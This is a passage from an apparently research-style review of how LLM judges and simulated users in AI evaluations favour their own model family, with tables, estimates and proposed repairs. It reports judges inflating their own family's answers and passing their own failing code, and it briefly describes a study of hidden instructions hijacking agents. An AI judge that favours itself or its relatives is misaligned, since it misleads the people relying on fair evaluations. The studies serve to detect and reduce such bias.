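| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.48 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | +0.55 |
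| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 0.29 | -0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Average | 1.22 | 0.58 | |

Every judge favoured its own single answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's win rate implies that it ranked its own answer about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked the same answer about 4.7. The effect was almost the same (1.26 places) when the researchers removed the grading criteria and asked only for a ranking. It appeared even when the names were hidden, and showing the judges who wrote each answer made it slightly smaller.

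The last column shows that raw scores can be misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher. The scores alone would suggest that Terra is biased against itself. The ranking probably differs because Terra scores everyone harshly, but its own answers a little less harshly.

Ranks have a different problem, because an answer near the top has little room to rise. The other judges already put Claude Opus 5's answers at about place 2.0 on average, so Opus could gain at most about one place by favouring itself, and it gained 0.97. A small gain in rank for a strong model may therefore reflect a strong preference.

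In conversations, the favour averaged 0.57 places when judges saw two turns, 0.53 for four, 0.62 for six and 0.61 for eight, counting each message from either side as a turn. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.17). Individual judges moved in opposite directions, with GPT-5.6 Sol's favour for itself rising from 0.77 places at two turns to 1.20 at eight, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's falling from 1.05 to 0.65.

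The shorter conversations are the opening turns of the longer ones, and even the longest has only four replies from the doctor, so the result on length may not carry over to a support chat with thirty messages. Judges favoured their own family about half as much in conversations as in single answers, but the questions also differed, so the format may not be the reason.

The study also looked for family preference. Judges ranked the two single answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The researchers point out that this figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, and they conclude that it can't show whether a model also favours its sibling. But their two averages allow a rough estimate. Let $x$ be the number of places by which a model raises its own answer, and $y$ the number by which its sibling raises that answer, both measured against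 the six judges from other families. The family figure is the average of the two, and the figure for own answers compares a model with seven judges, one of which is the sibling:

$$\frac{x+y}{2} = 1.27 \qquad\qquad x - \frac{y}{7} = 1.22$$

Solving these gives $x \approx 1.39$ and $y \approx 1.16$, so siblings favoured each other's answers almost as strongly as their own. The estimate assumes that all answers count equally in both figures, and as an average, it may hide large differences between families. If it is right, replacing a judge with another model from the same family would remove little of the bias.

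Doctors had not finished checking the rankings when the study came out, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher. Each model also wrote only one answer per question, so the study doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

### Small, null and reversed results

Several other studies checked their own judges for favouritism and found much less. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages could hijack AI agents. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had succeeded and was also one of the 19 models under test. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 2,996 of the same runs, and found GPT-4o-mini only 2.4 points more lenient towards its own family.

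Ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem. GPT-4o-mini tended to miss successful attacks. On its own, its agreement with human reviewers was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the three judges together reached 0.92.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) studied whether models abandon a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one. Three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, labelled every response and were also among the models tested. After accounting for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave in, the judges showed no consistent favouritism towards their own family. The GPT judge was 4.3 points more lenient than expected towards GPT's reasoning, the Claude judge was 7.7 points harsher than expected towards Claude's, and the Gemini judge was neutral towards Gemini's. In the pooled results, sharing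 a family with the judge changed the odds of a label by a factor of 1.02, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

The Claude judge may only look harsh towards its own family, because the expected rates depend on all three judges and the Gemini judge was erratic. Gemini flagged 31.1% of Claude's responses, while the other two judges averaged 46.0%, and it flagged 70.1% of GPT's, while they averaged 42.5%. Its low rate on Claude's responses makes both the Claude and GPT judges look harsh towards Claude. Similarly, the GPT judge's leniency towards GPT may partly reflect Gemini's harshness.

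Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether models keep following a standing instruction, such as a format for every reply, over a long dialogue. Three judges regraded 200 outputs, and none favoured its own family by more than 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. But with seven models, that is only about 29 outputs per model, so one changed verdict would move a model's pass rate by about 3.5 points, and the check would probably miss a bias of two or three points. Zhu and Yuan also write that the main judge never grades itself, but GPT-5.4 is both the main judge and one of the seven models.

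*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) is harder to reconcile with *Who Judges Matters*, because it used three of the same model families in the same sizes. Large Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models chose the better of two pieces of feedback on short stories, including feedback by their smaller siblings. Gemma favoured its sibling by 3.8 points and Llama by 2.6, but Qwen was 2.8 points harder on its sibling than the other two judges were. In *Who Judges Matters*, the Qwen judge favoured its family by 7.6 points.

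Judges in the story study differed by similar amounts when scoring unrelated models. The Gemma judge, for instance, was 5.1 points harder on Llama than the other judges were. With only three families, it is hard to tell family preference from ordinary disagreement between judges. The researchers had also trained versions of the three small models to write feedback that scored well on the same measures. This may have given the models a similar writing style and left less for a related judge to prefer, though nobody has tested this.

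*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects. It had models judge pairs of answers and turned the wins into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. GLM-4-Flash, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rated its own answers 90% higher than the other judges did, while GPT-4o rated its own 38% lower. The percentages are hard to interpret because an Elo scale has no natural zero, but they do show which way each judge leaned. GPT-4o favoured itself in *Play Favorites* but rated itself lower than other judges did in *UDA*. The two studies used different prompts, and *Play Favorites* compared GPT-4o with people while *UDA* compared it with other models. A judge's bias on one test may therefore not carry over to another.

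### Do factual questions reduce favouritism?

Judges favour their own family most consistently when they choose which answer is better overall. Most of the small and null results come from judges answering a narrow question, such as whether an attack succeeded or whether a model gave in. If this pattern is real, evaluators could reduce favouritism by asking judges factual questions instead of asking for general impressions.

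In *Play Favorites*, most judges favoured themselves more on open questions than on summaries, where the source text limits what a good answer can contain. However, the summaries came from older public datasets, and the researchers suspect that some judges had learned from human preferences on that data. The story study also weakens the evidence for this pattern, because it asked judges for open preferences and still found small effects in both directions.

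In *Play Favorites*, however, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves more on logical correctness, which includes factual accuracy, than on the other five qualities. This is the closest to a direct test, because the same judges scored the same answers on all six qualities. Ansari and colleagues also cite Pombal, Rei and Martins, who found that self-preference persisted when judges answered yes-or-no questions from a fully objective rubric.

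Verdicts could also show small effects even if favouritism is just as strong, because many factual questions have an obvious answer and a judge can only favour its own family in the doubtful cases. If 90% of cases were clear and a judge wrongly passed its own family in a quarter of the remaining 10%, the overall pass rate would rise by only 2.5 points, about the size of the leniency in INFUSE, even though the judge was badly biased in the doubtful cases. This example is invented, and none of these studies reports favouritism separately for clear and doubtful cases.

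The evidence can't settle how much judges favour their own family. The studies differ in their judges, tasks and units, and a rank among eight can't be converted into percentage points of leniency. Some measured how judges grade their own text, and others only how they grade text from other models in their family. A good test would have the same judges answer factual questions and choose between the same conversations, with human labels for the doubtful cases.

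## Why judges favour familiar text, and what can be done about it

The right repair for a biased judge depends on what causes the bias. Disguising who wrote a text helps if the judge recognises its own writing, but not if the judge shares the author's opinions. If the text really is better, there is nothing to repair. A different experiment would single out each explanation:

| Possible cause | Experiment that would single it out |
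|---|---|
| Recognition: the judge treats the text as its own | Keep the text the same and change only what the judge believes about who wrote it |
| Predictability: the judge finds the text easy to predict | Write versions of one answer that people rate equally but that the judge finds more or less predictable |
| Shared training: the judge and the author learned the same idea of a good answer | Train copies of one base model on different data, rewrite all their answers in one style, and see whose answers the judge prefers |
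| Quality: the text is better | Compare the judge's verdicts with an outside standard, such as a program's check or human ratings |

These causes overlap because the training that teaches a model what a good answer looks like also shapes how it writes. Text from a model in the judge's own family is therefore likely to be recognisable, predictable and agreeable to the judge.

### Does the judge recognise its own writing?

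*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 were shown pairs of news summaries. Each model was asked which summary it had written and, separately, which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

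The researchers note that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. The training also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have raised both measures. As a more direct test, the researchers swapped the labels showing who wrote each summary. On one of two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred whichever summary carried their own label. There was no clear effect on the other dataset or with Llama 2.

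In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested 21 newer models on summaries, chat, safety questions and code. Models did best when they compared two texts pasted into one message, much as a judge usually receives transcripts. But they tended to claim the better text as their own. They identified their own text almost perfectly against weaker models and did worse than guessing against stronger ones. Text quality did not fully explain their choices, since 21 of 23 model set-ups had an estimated accuracy above 50% against an equally strong rival.

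The same researchers trained three models to claim certain answers as their own and then used them as judges. Training GPT-OSS 20B to claim its own answers raised them by 0.76 places in its rankings, and training it to claim Qwen's answers raised those by 1.14 places. A judge can therefore come to prefer whichever answers it has learned to call its own. However, the effect was largest when the training prompts resembled the judging task, and Llama 3.1 8B's rankings mostly moved the other way. The training may only have taught a habit of choosing one model's style.

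*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested self-preference without differences in style. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the judges never saw another model's wording. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others on a 7-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated them highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the judges' strictness, and dropped two judges that barely distinguished between selections, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, indistinguishable from zero.

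They then told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label raised scores by about 0.4 points compared with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. Evaluators should therefore remove model names from transcripts, including anywhere the assistant introduces itself. This won't remove all favouritism, as the medical study by Ansari and colleagues showed.

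### Is familiar text easier to predict?

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability based on what came before. Suppose a judge reads "Your refund is approved" and gives the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are -0.69, -0.92, -0.22 and -1.39, and their average, the *per-token log-probability*, is -0.80. Suppose it also reads "Refund went through" and gives the words probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.4, for an average of -2.07. The closer the average is to zero, the easier the text is to predict. *Perplexity* expresses the same average on another scale, where lower means more predictable.

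*Who Judges Matters* measured this familiarity for its four model families. Judges gave text from their own family an average log-probability of -0.69 per token, compared with -1.38 for other text. This is equivalent to giving each token a probability of 50% instead of 25%. Since no judge read its own output, the difference reflects similarity between models in the same family.

The researchers then added predictability to their statistical model of the verdicts. Before this, the same-family coefficient was 0.299, which means that sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35%, after controls for quality, style and length. Adding predictability cut the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, which corresponds to an increase in odds of about 12%. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

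This doesn't prove that predictability causes 61% of family preference, for several reasons:

- Family and predictability are closely linked. Predictability would absorb part of the family coefficient even if judges were really responding to something else that relatives share, such as the same idea of a good answer.
- Clear, conventional writing may be both easier to predict and better.
- In this kind of model, a coefficient can change size when a new variable enters, even if the new variable has nothing to do with family.

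The researchers also measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. They say a stronger test would vary predictability while holding quality fixed. For example, the test could use two wordings of a refund message that customers rated equally good, one close to the judge's usual phrasing and one far from it. If judges from different families each chose the wording that was more predictable to them, that would be evidence that predictability influences their choices.

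Other studies give mixed support. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most judges favoured answers with lower perplexity, even when neither answer was their own. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to answer length and a judge's ability to recognise its own text than to perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a judge that favoured English answers over Chinese ones, and the bias remained when the difference in perplexity was the same. Predictability probably contributes to judges' preferences but doesn't fully explain them.

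### Do relatives share opinions as well as phrasing?

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of training data. Their *DBG score* is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate those answers get from "gold" judgments, the majority verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one pairing, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, against 54.5% from the gold judgments. Its score was therefore -2.2 points, meaning it slightly underrated its own answers relative to the gold judgments. The gold judgments matched human choices on 74 of 100 test pairs, so they are only an approximate standard.

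After the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the same conversations, the models' DBG scores were 2.1% and 1.1%. The paper gives two sets of comparison scores under the same model names. The first, 10.5% and 2.1%, is probably from the models before this training. The second, 6.1% and 7.6%, is from the versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on different data.

Shared training data therefore seems to reduce each model's preference for itself over the other. But it also makes the two models more alike, so they might both favour each other over an unrelated model, which the experiment didn't include. In the preference leakage experiment by Li, Sun and colleagues, judges did favour models that had been trained on the judges' answers. Neither study separates the effect of shared opinions from that of shared phrasing, because training passes on both.

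Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, came closer to separating the causes of self-preference. Judges compared two answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts, one right and one wrong. They had each judge first rewrite the rival's answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. Judges then chose their own wrong answers more often, although the preference should have disappeared if style were its only cause. Apparently, they went by which answer they agreed with.

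Style still mattered in another test, where the three larger models were more likely to choose the rival's correct answer when it came with an explanation they had written themselves. A judge can therefore favour a related model's phrasing, its opinions or both.

### When the text really is better

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 questions, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at most 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. They measured how often a model judging a pair chose its own answer regardless of which answer came first, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer regardless of order when two other models had written the pair.

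Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. Differences in quality are unlikely to explain effects this large, although two scoring models determined which answers counted as equal in quality. Human experts agreed with the scoring models' classification of pairs as equal or unequal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. The paper says it excluded the scoring models' families, but two of the 20 are Gemma models, which may be related to Gemini.

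The nine negative results are hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity always helps, since a model's own text should be the most familiar to it. Two of the nine models could hardly tell a much better answer from a much worse one, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better answer 84% of the time.

Pombal and colleagues used tasks where a program can check quality. Judges read code and predicted whether it would pass each of a set of tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code at about 20 times the rate for unrelated models' failing code. Some of this gap arose because a strong programmer's mistakes are harder to spot, but among answers of similar difficulty the ratio was still between 7 and 15. GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests overall, so these errors were rare.

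A model that misses a bug while writing code may miss it again when reading the code. That would be a shared blind spot, so "preference" may be the wrong word. Similarly, Chae and colleagues cite work by Roytburg and colleagues (2026) that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about quality.

### What each repair achieves

| Repair | Cause it targets | Measured gain | What it leaves in place |
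|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two words in the judge's own answer for synonyms | Recognition | Four judges rejected their own wrong answers 3 to 7 points more often | Three of them still chose their own wrong answers about two thirds of the time |
| Have another model rewrite both answers in one style | Recognition and predictability | DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the 70B version | Shared opinions |
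| Make the judge choose separately on five qualities | One general impression colouring the whole verdict | Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average across four judges | Most of the bias in three of the four |
| Adjust judges' scores towards their consensus | Biases peculiar to one judge | Correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81 | Biases that most judges share |

**Hiding authorship.** Human raters who compared 500 pairs found that Mahbub and Feng's synonym swaps did not noticeably change quality. The swaps may not work by hiding authorship, because Mistral Small gained the most but had identified its own text only 8% of the time before the change. Unexpected words also make text less predictable, which could produce the same gain. Mahbub and Feng changed only the judge's own answer. A fair evaluation would need to treat every assistant's text alike, which they did not test.

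**Rewriting into a common style.** In Chen and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers to be "attractive" or "humorous". Mahbub and Feng's results suggest that the judge should not do the rewriting. The rewriter should be unrelated to the judge and to every assistant, and it should be listed among the models in the evaluation. Chen and colleagues checked that rewriting preserved the meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts before and after. Such a check could easily miss a changed order number. Rewriting can also erase real differences in clarity, so it suits an evaluation of content better than one of customer experience.

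**Narrower rubrics.** In Yang and colleagues' method, the judge picks the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that wins the most criteria wins overall. Most of the average reduction in bias came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three models' bias fell by less than a fifth on average. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. The paper describes its baseline both as scoring answers separately and as choosing directly between them, so part of the reduction may come from the change of format.

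Pombal and colleagues found less bias when judges applied yes-or-no criteria than when they chose between two answers. Anand found that the match term was close to zero when judges chose between two answers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Pombal and colleagues counted only cases in which the judge's own answer should have lost.

Judges were slightly more biased when they saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a separate list of criteria for each, judges favoured themselves more on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. Evaluators should be especially careful with a related judge's scores for tone.

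**Changing the judge.** None of these studies retrained a judge to be neutral. St. Amand and colleagues showed that training can move a preference from one model to another without removing it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) adjusted a judge's internal activations to suppress self-preference, but according to Mahbub and Feng, this also reversed about half of the choices where the judge had correctly preferred its own answer.

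In *UDA*, Zhang and colleagues left the judges unchanged and trained a small network to correct their scores. Before the correction, judges scored themselves between 21% lower and 56% higher than the other judges did. The correction narrowed the range to between 15% lower and 4% higher. The network learns from the judges' consensus, so it can reinforce a bias that most of them share, and it may make an unusually accurate judge's scores worse.

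### Why conversations are harder to repair

The tests of synonym swaps, style rewriting and separate choices all used single answers. In a conversation, the assistant's habits also affect what the simulated user writes. If an assistant ends each reply with "Would you like me to check anything else?", the simulator may answer "Yes, please check my other order". An assistant that never makes such offers may never receive that request. Formatting and hedging can also affect the simulator, which may work through a list point by point or ask for reassurance after a cautious answer.

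Rewriting only the assistant's messages could leave the simulator replying to an offer that is no longer there. Rewriting both sides would fix the mismatch but leave the extra request in the transcript. A simulator from the judge's family could also make the whole conversation, including the assistant's replies, more predictable to the judge, since the judge predicts each message from the ones before it.

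Before the conversation starts, evaluators could instruct every assistant to use the same plain format, so that the simulator reacts to similar text from each. This would remove some differences in style, but it would test the assistants under an instruction that real customers' assistants may not be given.

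## Choosing the simulated user and checking whether it helps its relatives

Hiding authorship and rewriting style can make a judge fairer, but neither removes any help that the simulated user gave the assistant during the conversation.

### How a simulator can help an assistant

Simulators often give information away too early. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a simulated phone customer who opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," although the simulator's instructions were to wait until the assistant asked for such details. This message would save any assistant the work of identifying the caller, because the simulator wrote it before the assistant had asked for anything.

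How completely a simulator answers also affects every assistant's score. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, had a simulator write full replies, then gave each sentence a 40% chance of being replaced with the word "inaudible" before the assistant saw it. They tested small Qwen models, some of them trained for the task, on two sets of service tasks. Success fell in all 16 comparisons, by 4.9 to 14.7 points. Simulators that leave out different amounts would therefore produce different scores for the same assistant, regardless of model family.

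A simulator can also accept poor work. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* describes a simulated user who wanted a logo and a banner for a video channel. One assistant produced both images. Another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". This leniency helped the weaker assistant, but nothing suggests that it arose because the simulator and assistant came from the same model family. A shared family could matter when the simulator would have made the same omission itself, because it may then fail to notice that anything is missing.

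A family effect is most likely to show up in the simulated user's wording. A related simulator may describe a problem in the terms and order that the assistant expects, as with the tidy GPT-4o customer in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Given the same description, an unrelated assistant might need to ask an extra question or might misread the request.

Ending a conversation early can help the assistant when a judge reads only the transcript, because it may hide a fault that the next message would have exposed. When a program checks the database instead, an early ending usually makes the assistant fail the task. A simulator from the assistant's model family might be more likely to accept "I'll process that now" as proof that the work is done, though nobody seems to have tested this.

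Some help from the simulated user might even favour unrelated assistants. In a simulated software project from the same paper, the user diagnosed a programming mistake and told the assistant which calls to fix, while the real user had only complained that the program was "not updating". An assistant from the simulator's own family could probably have made any diagnosis the simulator offers, so such help may be more useful to an assistant from another family.

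### One assistant with seven simulators

Jain and Sandhu measured how far the choice of simulator moves a score when the assistant stays the same. GPT-5.5 handled 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering phone support, airlines, shops and banking, once with each of seven simulators. They also scored the simulators. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote between four and eight criteria per task from the simulator's private brief, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria, and Opus then graded the conversations without knowing which simulator had taken part. A simulator's fidelity is the share of its conversations that meet every criterion:

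$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j}\mathbf{1}\{\text{conversation } i \text{ meets criterion } j\}$$

Because of the product, a single breach makes the whole conversation count as zero.

| Simulator | GPT-5.5's mean reward | Simulator's fidelity | Simulator's cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 77.8% | $0.184 |
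| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.737 | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.720 | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 59.9% | $0.014 |

The same assistant scored 15 points higher with one simulator than with another. Bodhwani and colleagues saw a shift of similar size when they changed simulators on retail tasks. With only one run per task, the smaller gaps may be noise, but the largest is too big to be noise.

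GPT-5.5 scored lowest with one simulator from its own family and tied for second lowest with the other. Without a second assistant for comparison, this doesn't show that simulators lower the scores of assistants from their own family. GPT-5.4 mini was also the least faithful simulator, so its mistakes could have hidden any benefit of sharing a family. With it as the simulator, GPT-5.5 scored low on airline tasks (0.640, against 0.800 or more with the other simulators) and shop tasks (0.588), but its phone support and banking scores were in line with the rest.

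The score also doesn't reflect some of the help. Telling the assistant too much too soon was the most common breach, with 480 cases, and changed the success rate by only 4 points on average. But in successful conversations, the assistant made about one fewer tool call when the user had volunteered information, and it got the same reward. Departing from the goal was much less common, with 134 cases, but lowered the success rate by 52 points.

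### Four assistants with three Claude simulators

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's report on training the model of that name, gives τ²-bench scores for four assistants with Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5 in turn as the customer. None of the assistants is a Claude model, and the judge stayed the same throughout. All four scored highest with Sonnet 5 in all three kinds of task. The largest change was in GLM-4.5-Air's score on retail tasks, which rose from 57.0% with Sonnet 4 to 80.7% with Sonnet 5.

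Most of this is due to how strict the simulator is, since Sonnet 5 is an easier simulated user for every assistant. Newer simulators aren't always easier, though. On phone support tasks, all four assistants did worse with Sonnet 4.5 as the user than with the older Sonnet 4.

Strictness doesn't explain everything, because the assistants' scores rose by different amounts. On the retail tasks where GLM-4.5-Air gained 23.7 points, Nemotron-3-Super gained 18.2, an early version of Rufus-Air 17.5, and INTELLECT-3 7.3. The gains of GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 differed most, even though both were trained from the same base model. So two assistants with no known tie to a simulator can differ by 16 points in how much they benefit from it. In the sum of terms from the start of the report, this is a large pairing term without kinship, and a claimed family effect has to be distinguishable from differences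 of this size.

The ranking varied less than the scores across simulators. The order in phone support never changed, and Rufus-Air always led on retail, though by as little as 0.2 points. On airline tasks, Nemotron-3-Super led with two of the simulators, and Rufus-Air led by half a point with the third.

### Does a GLM simulator help a GLM assistant?

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested related and unrelated assistants with two simulators, although it was studying something else. The benchmark has 580 service tasks in ten areas, and each simulated customer has an emotion, such as frustration or relief. A program checks the final database, and the assistant also fails if the customer gives up in annoyance. Each assistant tried every task three times with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as the customer and three times with Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

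With the Qwen customer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat GLM-5.3 by 55.9% to 51.9%. With the GLM customer, GLM-5.3 won by 78.6% to 77.5%. The other assistants' results considerably weaken the case that the GLM simulator helped its relative, though these four numbers alone would suggest it did. The scores below are averages over the ten areas.

| Assistant | Related simulator | With Qwen customer | With GLM customer | Gain (points) |
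|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | GLM | 51.9% | 78.6% | 27 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | none known | 49.3% | 74.1% | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen | 50.0% | 73.6% | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | none known | 55.9% | 77.5% | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking version) | Qwen | 36.0% | 55.6% | 20 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | none known | 35.1% | 54.7% | 20 |
| MiniMax-M3 | none known | 37.0% | 56.3% | 19 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | none known | 38.6% | 57.0% | 18 |

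Every assistant gained at least 18 points, so the GLM customer was easier for all of them. GLM-5.3 gained the most, but only about 2 points more than Kimi, which has no known tie to either simulator. That gap is no more than noise, since the standard error of a difference between two gains would be about 2 points if all the runs were independent. The 5-point gap between GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek is harder to attribute to chance, but differences between unrelated assistants in the Rufus-Air comparison were three times as large.

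The Qwen assistants provide a second test. If a Qwen customer had been helping them, they should have gained less than the other assistants when it was replaced, but they didn't. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B, a sibling of the simulator, started level with Muse-Glimmer and MiniMax-M3 and gained as much as they did. Qwen3.8-27B gained more than DeepSeek.

Results for single areas don't suggest a general advantage for GLM-5.3 either. On school tasks, its score fell from 65.3% to 57.3% when its relative simulated the user, while Kimi's rose from 68.7% to 88.0%. GLM-5.3's biggest gain was on travel tasks, from 32.0% to 90.0%, but the other three leading assistants also gained at least 44 points there. Overall, the data fit a GLM family effect of a few points, or none.

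Singh and colleagues also used Qwen3-235B to write the tasks, and ran the candidate tasks with it as both customer and assistant to find those that needed changing. They then corrected many tasks by hand. The same model checked whether the simulated customers had made things up, and confirmed only 124 such errors in 6,961 failed conversations. It was checking its own work, and an unrelated checker found far more problems with the same simulator in a Japanese benchmark.

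### What the Japanese benchmark adds

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ-bench's tasks for Japan and tried three models as the customer. GPT-5.6 Sol, which has no known tie to the three, looked for the simulators' mistakes. The table shows the share of conversations with a simulator mistake serious enough to affect the result.

| Simulator | GLM-5.2 as assistant | Qwen3.5-397B as assistant | Qwen3.5-9B as assistant |
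|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 23.9% | 22.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0% | 45.6% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.3% | 52.3% | 41.7% |

Qwen3-235B, the simulated customer that looked reliable when it checked itself, made a serious mistake in 42% to 52% of these conversations. This range isn't directly comparable with the self-check result, because Singh and colleagues counted only invented information, in English, while GPT-5.6 Sol also counted rule-breaking and missed actions, in Japanese. Even so, the gap is large enough to make self-checking a poor guarantee of reliability.

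The researchers chose GLM-5.2 as their simulator, partly because it made at least as many mistakes with a GLM assistant as with the others. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the simulator helps its relative, because a mistake can help or hurt an assistant. A simulator could also make the same number of mistakes with every assistant and still word its requests in a way that suits one family.

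Another count in the paper comes closer to the assistants' scores. GPT-5.6 Sol also sorted the failed conversations by cause. On retail tasks, the GLM customer caused 36 of the GLM assistant's failures, out of 342 conversations, but only 16 of Qwen3.5-397B's. Most of the simulator's failures came from ending the conversation before the task was finished. If anything, the GLM assistant suffered more from its relative's mistakes than the Qwen assistant did. (Gemma 4 31B, which is unrelated to the customer, suffered 37.)

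The researchers suspected that GLM-5.2 was following its Japanese instructions poorly, so they gave it the general rules for playing a customer in English and told it to keep speaking Japanese. The GLM assistant's successes rose from 279 to 305, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 291 to 299. This reversed the two assistants' ranking, as happened with GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek in the emotion benchmark, but here the simulator was the same model before and after. A reversed ranking therefore doesn't show that kinship caused the change, because changing the prompt can also reverse a ranking.

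Yano and colleagues also used only GLM-5.2 in the test runs that checked whether J-tau's tasks could be solved, and they acknowledge that this could build the model's biases into the benchmark. Tasks that GLM-5.2 failed got a closer look, but a task it solved through a lucky reading of the instructions might have stayed in. The published scores show no sign of a large advantage for GLM-5.2, which scored lower than Qwen3.5-397B on retail tasks and lower than Claude Fable 5 on all three kinds of task.

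### Assistants that practised with the simulator

An assistant can also be tied to a simulator through training. Developers increasingly train assistants by having them talk to simulated users and rewarding success, and the assistant may then learn the habits of one particular simulator.

In a small side experiment, Bao and colleagues trained Qwen assistants with either gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b, two open OpenAI models, as the customer. After four passes through the training tasks, each assistant did better with the customer it had practised with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes the order had reversed. They took this to mean that a simulator's size doesn't determine how difficult it is as a user. For an evaluator, it means that practising with a simulator can give an assistant a temporary advantage of several points with it, even when the two models come from different companies.

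A larger test by Singh and colleagues points the other way. They trained three small Qwen models on successful conversations with a customer played by Qwen3-235B. Training raised the models' scores by 14 to 20 points when Qwen3-235B also played the customer in the evaluation. The scores rose by 17 to 25 points when the customer was GLM-5.2, which wasn't used in training. So the assistants had learned more than how to deal with one customer. They learned from finished transcripts rather than by trial and error with the simulator, which may have made them less likely to pick up its quirks.

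### Detecting a simulator that plays favourites

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* defines "agent favoritism" as a simulated user going easier on one assistant than on the others. The simulated user excuses that assistant's errors, accepts imperfect work and gives warmer feedback, while its goal, requirements and writing style stay the same. The researchers instructed GPT-5.6 Terra to favour a chosen assistant to see which measures of simulator quality would penalise this bias.

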